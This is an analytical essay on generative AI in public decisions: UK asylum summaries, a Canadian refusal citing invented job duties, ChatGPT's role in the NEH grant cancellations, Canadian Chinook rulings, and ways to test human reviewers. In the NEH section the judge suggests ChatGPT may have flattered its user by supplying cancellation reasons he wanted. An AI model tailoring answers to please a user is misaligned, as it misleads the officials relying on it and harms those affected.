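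It isn't known which tool, if any, produced the reference. The policy search tool is an obvious candidate because it answers questions from these notes, but a caseworker could have used a commercial chatbot. *Großbritannien*, an article in the Austrian political magazine ZurZeit, quotes Tuckett as saying that inspectors found staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews.

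Whichever it was, this mistake was much easier to catch than a wrong number of detentions, because anyone who tried to open the note on Morocco would have found that there wasn't one. Caseworkers must consult the full note, and they would have caught the error if they had tried to. The department's problem in this case was less that the check was difficult than that nobody did it.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

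In a similar Canadian case, the government itself disclosed that it had used generative AI. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence. In February 2026, the immigration department refused her application because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed.

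Adé's refusal letter described her work as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian immigration lawyer, reports that she has never done any of this and did not claim otherwise in her application.

The letter also carried a disclaimer stating that the department had used generative AI to support the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended a decision. The Toronto Star, which broke the story in March, believed it was the first time the department had explicitly referred to generative AI in an immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset, quotes the newspaper's report. The department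 insisted that a human officer had made the final decision and that generative AI had played no part in it.

That may be true in the sense the department intends. An officer probably compared the job duties in front of him with the experience Adé had claimed and concluded that they did not match. If the duties had been real, the refusal might have been reasonable. But if a model supplied the only fact the refusal depended on, it strongly influenced the result without recommending anything.

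The mismatch should also have been a warning. The officer had an application from an immunologist and a description of someone who builds control panels. She might have misrepresented her work, or the description might have been wrong. The letter was based on the first explanation, which counted against her. An officer who suspected the software could have settled the question in a minute by opening her employment documents.

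Her lawyer assumed that the software had hallucinated her job description, and said he would love to see what the officer saw. That would help, because there are several ways in which the error could have arisen:

- The model may have invented the duties.
- The software may have given the model another applicant's documents, in which case the description could be an accurate summary of somebody else's job.
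- The model may have assigned her to the wrong occupation and described the usual duties of that occupation.
- The model's text may have been correct, and an officer may have pasted the wrong paragraph into the letter.

The duties are specific enough that any of these is plausible. Each would call for a different remedy, and the last would not be a model error. The department's public statements do not establish which one happened, but a log of the input, the model's raw output and the officer's edits would.

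It is also unclear what the officer did to verify the content. He may have read the text and found it coherent, compared it with the wrong file, or clicked a box without reading it. He cannot have compared it carefully with Adé's own documents and found that they matched. The statement that an officer had verified everything was therefore no evidence that the content was right, and it may have made the letter more persuasive to anyone else who handled the file.

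Adé's lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened her file. That does not mean the department admitted how the mistake happened or approved her application. Powell's column, published in April, does not give a final outcome.

She could challenge the error because the letter repeated it, and anyone who knew her work could see that the duties were wrong. If the model had left out her research duties instead, she might have had no false sentence to point to. The disclaimer also helped by giving her lawyer a reason to ask about the software. British asylum claimants get no such notice and do not see the summary.

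### Two contrasts from social work and veterans' benefits

In a near miss in social work, a social worker read a summary by Microsoft Copilot and noticed that it was wrong. Social workers often know the people they write about, so they may be able to check the text against their own knowledge of the facts, much as an asylum interviewer does. The case illustrates when reading the output alone can work, although we can't tell from it how many other wrong summaries went unnoticed.

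The dispute over disability claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers limited evidence about generative AI. Critics connect errors in claims with the department's use of automation, but this link is only a correlation, and the two sides disagree about both the staffing figures and the number of errors. If a department automates more of its work while its staff or caseload is changing, errors could rise for reasons unrelated to the software. Nobody has shown that the department's tool is generative, either, and it might simply follow coded rules.

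## What a human signature settles in law

Courts ask separately who is responsible for a decision, who made it, and whether the reasons for it are good, although an official's name at the bottom of a letter seems to settle all three. Kémy Adé's refusal letter stated that an officer had verified its content, so she knew whom to hold responsible, but the job duties in it were still wrong.

### How ChatGPT helped to cancel 1,400 grants

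On 7 May 2026, US federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 research and education grants. The grants, worth over $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The cancellation was the agency's largest up to then. Scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and individual grantees had sued.

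In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) responded by rating every grant made since January 2021 for its connection to those subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body the President had created to cut spending, then took over. Neither had previously worked in government or reviewed humanities projects.

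Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, so he went back to those that staff had rated as unrelated to the President's orders. He worked as follows:

1. He took the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.
2. He gave the description to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, under 120 characters long, and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation.
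3. He copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined the results with the staff ratings.
4. He sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair.

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and testified that he was unsure how it understood the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

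McMahon suggests ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox was looking for reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, but she cites no test of it. The words "relate at all" in the prompt could explain many of the answers by themselves, since most humanities projects have some connection to culture or identity. ChatGPT's explanations are also poor evidence of what produced its answers, because the prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" before the explanation.

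The judge could rely on the explanations as evidence of the officials' reasons without knowing whether they accurately described the model's computation, because Fox adopted them as his own and defended several of them under oath. When asked why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI, he said that it focused on a single race.

### The acting chair's name

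Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. He noticed that some of the explanations made no sense. On 1 April 2025, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its "DEI Rationale" showed no connection to DEI, but he added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

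Fox drafted the cancellation notices and sent them from an email address outside the agency. DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature at the bottom, though McDonald had agreed only to the use of his name.

One version of the notice told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. It mentioned the President's agenda but not DEI or ChatGPT. The officials had not checked whether individual grantees had broken their terms. The official's name and the stated reasons would both have given anyone who had only the letter the wrong idea of how the government chose the grants.

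The real process came out because the judge demanded more evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. None mentioned generative AI or explained how the grants were chosen. In December 2025, McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath.

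The record still had gaps. McDonald testified that he had set messages on the private messaging app Signal to delete themselves within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the lost messages because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss harmed their case.

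### Three grounds, and one claim left open

The ruling rests on three grounds:

- **Power.** Congress gave authority over the grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. Lawyers call an act outside an official's legal powers *ultra vires*. The government argued that McDonald had made the decisions, and he testified that he was "the final decider". But he could not explain why the lists spared some grants and cancelled others. DOGE had prepared the lists, overruled his objections and sent the notices, so the judge called his name "a fig leaf".
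- **Free speech.** Officials cancelled 1,057 grants solely because they associated them with DEI, which the judge treated as a viewpoint. They also targeted grants because the previous administration had awarded them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids both.
- **Equal protection.** Officials used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick grants. ChatGPT's explanations were part of the evidence. So was a list of search terms, including "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay", that Fox had run through the grant descriptions himself.

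The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, and that Fox had used its answers only for context. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files citations invented by AI and then blames the software. She wrote that once the government adopts such classifications, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

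Under this part of the ruling, the government was responsible because its officials acted on the output, and it would have been equally responsible if the notices had gone out unsigned. A signature makes responsibility easier to prove, but an agency can't avoid responsibility by leaving its notices unsigned.

A ruling on a fourth claim would have been more useful to people who receive AI-assisted decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The plaintiffs argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. A ruling might have settled whether an agency can base a decision on a chatbot's one-line account of a project when nobody has read the application.

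McMahon left the claim undecided. Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and winning this one would have gained the plaintiffs nothing further. Her ruling therefore does not establish what standard of reasoning an agency must meet when its reasons come from a model.

The decision also comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The associations had already appealed an earlier order that dismissed part of their case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the litigation as ongoing in June 2026. A higher court may still disagree on some of the issues.

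### Why deliberate misuse reveals little about careful review

The grants case is weak evidence about what happens when an official properly checks a model's output. By his own account, Fox used ChatGPT to find material that would justify more cancellations. He was not trying to find out whether its answers were accurate.

More careful checking would not have made the decisions lawful either, because the test Fox applied was itself unlawful. If he had read every application and corrected every mistaken label, he would probably have spared the Roman laws and the Boston Pops. But he would still have cancelled the documentary about the Colfax Massacre, because he thought its focus on one race made it DEI, and that cancellation would still have been unconstitutional. If McDonald had really made the decisions, the argument about power would have been much weaker, but the other two grounds would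 have remained.

In most casework the reverse is true. A caseworker who decides an asylum claim has the authority and applies a lawful test, and the doubt is about whether she checked the facts. The ruling doesn't establish how much checking would be enough, but it does suggest what evidence a judge might look for. An agency whose reviewers had rejected some outputs and recorded why could at least answer the question that Fox could not, although this would not prove that the reviewers had caught the important errors.

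Jordan Ascher (2026) argues in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that language models are tools, and that agencies go wrong when they treat them as decision-makers or sources of expertise. That is a fair reading of what the judge wrote about responsibility. Ascher also argues that agencies should use these models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. This is good advice, but it goes beyond the ruling, which did not set a general standard of review.

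Ascher also observes that ChatGPT's blunt explanations gave the plaintiffs a kind of proof that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who skimmed the same descriptions and formed the same view on her own would have left much less evidence. So using a model can make a decision easier to challenge, provided the agency keeps the prompts and outputs and a court orders it to hand them over.

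### Canadian challenges to software-assisted refusals

Canada's Federal Court has dealt with a more ordinary situation, in which immigration officers use software called Chinook to get through a large number of applications. According to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), the immigration department describes Chinook as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from its case system in a more convenient form. The software also helps officers prepare the reasons for their decisions. The department says that Chinook uses no AI for decisions and does not recommend outcomes, so these cases are only indirect evidence of how the court would treat a generative model.

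In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant argued that AI had in effect refused a work permit through Chinook. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI played a part. The refusal stood. Later applicants had more success when they attacked the reasons instead of the software:

| Case | What the court found about Chinook | What the court found about the decision |
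|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | An officer decided, not the software | The refusal stood |
| *Raja* (2023) | No evidence that it had caused the officer to overlook anything | The argument about Chinook failed |
| *Safarian* (2023) | It appeared to have generated standard wording, which is not always improper | The reasons were illogical |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | It had not necessarily caused the error | The officer did not properly consider the applicant's study plan |
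| *Mehrara* (2024) | No sufficient link to the officer's error | The reasons did not answer detailed evidence about the applicant's career |

These rulings follow from Canada's general standard for reviewing official decisions, which the Supreme Court set out in *Vavilov* (2019). A decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. Applicants can sometimes show that a decision fails this standard by comparing the officer's reasons with their own submissions, without learning anything about the software. In *Mehrara*, the officer doubted the logic of a study plan that the applicant had explained at length, and the court could see the mismatch from the text.

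That approach may work less well for generated text. In *Safarian*, the standard wording was a clue that the officer might not have thought about the application. A language model can write a refusal that mentions the applicant's university, her last job and her business plan, even if no officer has read about them. Judges could still find errors by comparing the letter with the evidence, but they would lose the clue that generic wording provides.

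The court's approach also disadvantages applicants whose main complaint is about the software. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that they have to show how the software affected their case but often cannot get the information they need. The American grantees would have been in much the same position if the judge had accepted the first 27 documents. In *Mehrara*, the court decided it did not need the material Chinook had generated, because the problem with the reasons was plain without it. But it cautioned that routinely deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where it includes risk indicators.

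The same court is stricter with lawyers. In *Hussein* (2025), a lawyer relied on nonexistent court rulings produced by an AI research tool. He had not checked them, and did not disclose his use of AI until the court had asked several times. The court held that lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI, that a person must verify its output, and that his conduct justified an order on costs. Karas describes the standards for government and lawyers as equally rigorous. This seems too generous to the government, since none of the Chinook rulings required officers to tell applicants about the software. Adé learned about the role of generative AI only because the department chose to mention it in her letter.

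### When the score is the decision

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person has the final say. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender received a woman's score and refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain the information it held about her and to delete some of it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

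But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. A bank employee could therefore approve every refusal without changing who or what had in effect made the decision.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knows, but it would not count as having made a decision. A similar gap could easily arise when a public body buys a tool from a company and neither accepts that it has to explain the result.

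*SCHUFA* and *Haghshenas* contradict each other less than they appear to, because the European judges applied legislation written for automated decisions, while the Canadian judge applied a general test of whether a decision is reasonable. The consequences also differ. A finding like the one in *SCHUFA* gives the person the rights that go with an automated decision, including the right to a meaningful explanation, and requires the organisation to have a specific legal basis for deciding in that way, but it does not mean that the refusal was wrong.

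The court in *Haghshenas* found it enough that an officer had made the decision, whereas under *SCHUFA* it matters how often the person departs from the machine's output. If a tool marks asylum files "refuse" and caseworkers agree in 98% of cases, a claimant's lawyer has useful evidence, though not proof, that they rely heavily on the tool. A summary proposes no outcome, so the lawyer could instead look for cases where it differs from the transcript and count how often the decision letter follows the summary.

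### The legal opinion on the UK asylum tools

The Open Rights Group's legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools appeared in March 2026, a month before the summary tool went live. Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote it. Their argument is detailed, but no court has endorsed it, and the group that paid for it is campaigning against the tools. The Electronic Immigration Network's report, *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, sets out the main points.

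The barristers first argue that the Home Office may not have investigated the tools well enough. English law requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides, a duty named after *Tameside* (1976). In their view, the Home Office could breach this duty by failing to assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination, and whether a non-AI alternative would save as much time. The department could reply that it ran a pilot and published an evaluation. Judges usually let the public body decide how much inquiry is enough, unless its view is unreasonable, but the barristers argue that the stakes in asylum cases may call for a higher standard.

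The barristers' second argument is that a caseworker must consider everything relevant, and there is "a significant risk" that one who relies on summaries will overlook something. They add that an inaccurate summary could lead to a decision based on a mistake of fact. The strength of this argument depends on whether caseworkers read all the evidence, as the Home Office instructs them to. A caseworker who has read it has probably met her duty, whatever the summary left out, but the instruction does not make her decision lawful if she has not followed it.

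The barristers also argue that fairness entitles claimants to see the summary and to know that the department is using AI and how. This is probably their best point. EIN quotes them as saying that a claimant is "well-placed to correct" a summary of her own interview, and the department accepts that it does not specifically tell claimants about the tools. The government could answer that a summary is an internal note, and that officials have never had to show people every note a colleague wrote about their file. But the barristers argue that the tools do more than organise the evidence, because they create new text that may filter out crucial facts.

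A refusal might be unlawful for any of these reasons even if a caseworker with full authority signed the letter and sincerely believed what it said.

### What the caseworker's name is worth to the claimant

If the woman in the invented asylum case challenges her refusal in the UK, the caseworker's name on the letter helps her in two ways. It shows that the decision is the Home Office's, so the department can't disown the word "once" by saying a model wrote it. It also identifies the caseworker, who should know whether she herself opened the transcript.

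The second benefit may be smaller than it sounds. Lawyers in the grants case could question the officials under oath and read their emails. But English judges who review the lawfulness of a decision rarely hear witnesses in person, and the caseworker who refused an asylum claim does not normally give evidence at the appeal, so the claimant's lawyer may have to rely on whatever the department discloses about how the caseworker used the summary.

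The caseworker has the power to decide because English law has long allowed officials to act in a minister's name, a principle the Court of Appeal set out in *Carltona* (1943). Her signature does not give her that power. If a contractor had decided the claim and added her name afterwards, the decision would be open to much the same objection as the grant cancellations.

The caseworker's signature does not make the reasons adequate either. The letter argues that one short detention shows no lasting police interest, but it does not address the second detention or the threat to the brother. The Canadian applicants won because the reasons in their cases had similar gaps. An English court could likewise find that the caseworker had ignored important evidence, without deciding whether the model, the caseworker or both were at fault.

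The mistake about the detentions might also be enough by itself. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), which concerned two asylum claims, the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if:

- the decision-maker was mistaken about an existing fact, including whether evidence on a matter was available
- the true fact is uncontentious and anyone can verify it objectively
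- the claimant and her advisers were not responsible for the mistake
- the mistake played a material part in the decision, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Her lawyer would do best to argue that the caseworker was mistaken about what evidence she had given. The Home Office might dispute whether police detained her twice, but it could hardly dispute that she said so in her interview, because the words are on page 31.

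She would probably appeal to a tribunal instead, where a judge can hear her account and decide the facts afresh. The judge could correct the number of detentions and consider the threat to her brother without learning that a model wrote the summary.

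## Stronger review and institutional oversight

A tribunal might correct the number of detentions, but only months after the refusal and only for a claimant who appeals. To catch such mistakes earlier, an agency can change how its caseworkers review each output. It can also test the tool and its reviewers together, and some critics think the law should require evidence from such tests before an agency uses the tool.

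### A provisional judgement first

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may never form her own view. One remedy is to have her write down a provisional judgement before she sees the output. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting the output without question.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing people its suggestions and explanations. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An expert quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in high-stakes fields to be more willing to tolerate the extra effort, while people making routine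 decisions typically abandon tools that require it. Asylum work is both high-stakes and routine, since a caseworker may make several decisions in a day and each can be momentous for the claimant.

A trial with doctors was less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first and averaged 85%. The other answered first and averaged 75%, then revised their answers after seeing the analysis and averaged 82%. The gap between 85% and 82% could be chance, but the doctors who answered first scored about nine percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute longer per case, though that could be chance too.

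This is weak evidence against using provisional judgements to catch errors. The model alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, so following it more closely would tend to raise the doctors' scores. The study did not include planted errors to test who noticed them.

However, doctors in the trial who answered first had to paste their answers into the tool, and the model often produced the same ones. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A caseworker should therefore keep her provisional judgement out of the prompt, because the model may simply repeat it.

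The measure takes little time with a drafting tool, because the caseworker writes the outcome and her main grounds in a few lines before asking for the letter. It takes much longer with a summary, because she has to read the whole interview transcript before she can form her own view. An agency could test whether a forcing step changes reviewers' minds by asking them to rate a draft before and after it, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did in an online experiment with 214 people.

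### Planted errors

Airports can measure what their baggage screeners miss. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or other banned item into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. The airport knows how many pictures it planted, so it can calculate the share that screeners found. According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020), the technique also improves screeners' vigilance and detection. One likely reason is that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the planted pictures make them more common. Screeners also get regular feedback, which they almost never get from real threats.

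An agency could do the same with a small share of its summaries. The software would change "twice" to "once" in one summary and delete the threat to a brother from another. After the reviewer finished checking a summary, the software would show her what it had altered and restore the original before she decided the claim.

The results would measure the office's performance more reliably than any one person's. If reviewers found 35 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. Five planted errors would be too few to tell whether a caseworker who found three of them was excellent or poor.

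The first weeks of use are probably the best time to start stronger review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. The radiologists who were so badly misled by wrong suggestions had first received ten correct ones.

Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and staff may resent the test. If the errors are more obvious than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. A planted error that reached a real decision would be a scandal. The evidence that planting works comes from baggage screening, where a screener judges one image at a time, and it is unclear whether the gain in vigilance would carry over to reviewing a 50-page file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests of oversight will range from simple checklists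 to resource-intensive methods. Planting errors would be one of the more demanding options, but it measures detection directly, which a checklist can't do.

### Tracking corrections and rejections

An agency can also record what reviewers change. Counting accepted and rejected summaries is too crude, because a language model's output can be partly right, and a reviewer may accept a summary after fixing two sentences. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises partly right output as a difficulty in measuring over-reliance. If the agency logs each correction with the page that prompted it, it may find that most corrections concern events late in the transcript, and change the tool's instructions.

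The number of rejections can mislead managers, since it falls both when the tool improves and when reviewers stop looking. Planted errors help managers tell which has happened. In the earlier worked example, reviewers rejected 25 of 1,000 summaries. If they caught 28% of planted errors, about 89 summaries would actually be faulty (25 ÷ 0.28), a rate of 9% instead of 2.5%. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that every rejection was correct.

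Reviewers also reject good output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies of US judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green suggests that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities. An asylum agency could compare how often reviewers reject output for applicants of different nationalities, and have a second person check a sample of the rejections against the transcripts.

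Logging a correction takes perhaps a minute or two. Rejection targets are a greater danger than the added time. If managers expect reviewers to reject 5% of summaries, reviewers will probably reject 5% regardless of how many contain errors. None of the experiments with caseworkers or doctors tested whether tracking corrections makes people better at finding errors, so the reason to track them is what the agency could learn.

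### Protected time

Protected time means hours reserved for checking, which managers can't fill with new cases. Caseworkers need it because, however sceptical they are, they can't check pages they have no time to read. Research is mixed on whether time pressure also makes people defer to machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less.

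Lawmakers sometimes regulate how long people spend checking things. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time, and that many airports would find longer sessions more practical. The limit also addresses fatigue, while caseworkers mainly need a minimum time for each review. An agency could set that minimum by document length, for example two minutes per page.

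Protected time is likely to be the most expensive of these measures, because reading every transcript in full takes a long time. An agency could reduce the cost by requiring a full reading only before it refuses asylum. It would then be more likely to miss errors that lead it to grant asylum wrongly, but those errors don't send anyone back to danger.

Staff should spend some of their time handling cases without the tool. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewing erodes the expertise it requires, and asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the feel for a strategic omission. The article provides no measurements to support this argument. An agency that kept some unaided casework could compare those files with the rest, which might show whether the worry is justified.

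### Letting the claimant correct the summary

The claimant knows her own account without reading anything. If the agency sent her the summary before deciding and told her that a model wrote it, she could correct the number of detentions in minutes. She might well also ask why it left out her brother, because she would be looking for the events that made her leave.

In the worked example, reviewers missed 65 faulty summaries. If half of the affected claimants reported the fault, about 33 would remain, though that proportion is a guess. None of the experiments on reviewers tested correction by the person affected, so the argument depends on what claimants can be expected to know.

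The agency would have to translate the summary, allow time for a reply and compare each correction with the transcript. It would also need a rule that separates corrections from new evidence. "I said twice, on page 31" is a correction, and an official should not treat it as a sign that her story has changed.

Some claimants can't read, have no lawyer or are afraid to contradict an official. Green criticises rights to human review after an automated decision because they put the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the means or knowledge to use those rights. Asking the claimant before the decision avoids the harm, but she still carries the burden, so an agency shouldn't take her silence as confirmation. She also has little reason to correct a mistake in her favour, and can't check the policy tool's answer.

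### How many clean checks an audit needs

The measures so far aim to improve the review of single cases. An audit instead estimates how often the tool is wrong overall, by having experts check a random sample of outputs against their sources. Suppose the true error rate is p. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is:

(1 − p)^n

An auditor who finds no errors can rule out any rate that would have made such a result very unlikely. With the usual 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

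p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, a run of 300 clean checks would happen only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). To show a rate below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean checks. Errors in the sample raise the number:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Checks needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
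| 0 | 3.0/n | About 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630 |

A good tool can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, comfortably within the target, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without an error. An agency should plan for a larger sample and decide in advance how many errors it will accept.

This calculation holds only if auditors find every error. If they find only 70%, 300 clean checks show that the error rate is below about 1.4%. The sample must also be random and the tool must stay the same, so a new model version means starting again. Reading a transcript and comparing it with the summary takes 115 minutes, so 300 checks take 575 hours. Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. Even if every one had passed, that would have shown only that the error rate was below about 1.5%.

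An overall rate also reveals little about rare groups. Suppose 2% of claimants speak a language that the department's interpreters handle badly, which makes the transcripts confusing. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If all six summaries were clean, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 39%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number, so this uses the full formula.)

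The full sample could show no errors even if the tool often made mistakes about the group. If the tool got 20% of that group's summaries wrong and no others, the overall error rate would be 0.4%, and 300 random checks would find no errors about 30% of the time. To show that the group's error rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 checks from that group, all without errors. Ten such groups would need 3,000 checks, or 5,750 hours. The rarest groups may not have 300 cases in a year, and for them the agency might do better to have a person read every file in full.

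### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks that governments ask human reviewers to do too much. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His argument has four premises:

1. Laws and policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do what those policies ask of them.
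3. The requirement therefore makes flawed systems look safe without making them safe.
4. It also shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

He concludes that agencies should have to justify a system with evidence and win public approval before they use it, an approach he calls institutional oversight.

A survey of 41 policy documents from around the world supports the first premise. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Ten of the 41 concern two kinds of controversial US risk assessment, so the collection isn't a balanced sample of the world's rules. But the newer European, British, American and Canadian rules still rely on a competent person, though usually alongside testing and other duties.

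Green's evidence about how well people can oversee algorithms comes mostly from risk scores and other predictions. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He also cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in which automation bias persisted after training.

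Human oversight does sometimes work. Green himself notes that staff using the Allegheny child welfare tool overrode many of its errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that people have intervened successfully when their self-driving cars were in danger, and that users easily spot many false statements by chatbots. So the claim is too strong if it means that oversight never works. Green applies it as a presumption that holds until somebody tests the oversight, which is much more defensible.

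Green's premise is in one way weaker for generative tools, because a caseworker who doubts a summary can check it against the transcript, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will offend again. Green also argues that reviewers face an almost impossible task because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people do. But agencies often buy summarising tools to save time, and a caseworker with the transcript may be more accurate than the tool, though she usually lacks the time to check.

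Green uses *State v. Loomis* (2016) to show how oversight lends legitimacy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds the reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain. The Home Office's position has a similar tension, because the more thoroughly caseworkers read the transcript, the less time a summary can save.

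This part of the argument shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend a system, but not that they would have rejected the system if the law had not mentioned oversight. Some agencies might have bought it anyway and used it with no reviewer.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but the decision to use such a system was not theirs.

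Blame may be harder to shift in court. The judge in the humanities grants case held the government responsible for what its officials did with ChatGPT. Inside an agency, though, a manager can still discipline the caseworker who missed page 31 and leave the one-page limit in place. The rules can also make it less clear who is responsible. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes how responsibility for mitigating automation bias is divided unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems.

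### Justification and approval before use

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first write a public report on two questions. One is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and he mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

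| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Asylum decisions need considerable discretion, so a summary tool would be acceptable only if it were trustworthy and research showed that it improved caseworkers' decisions.

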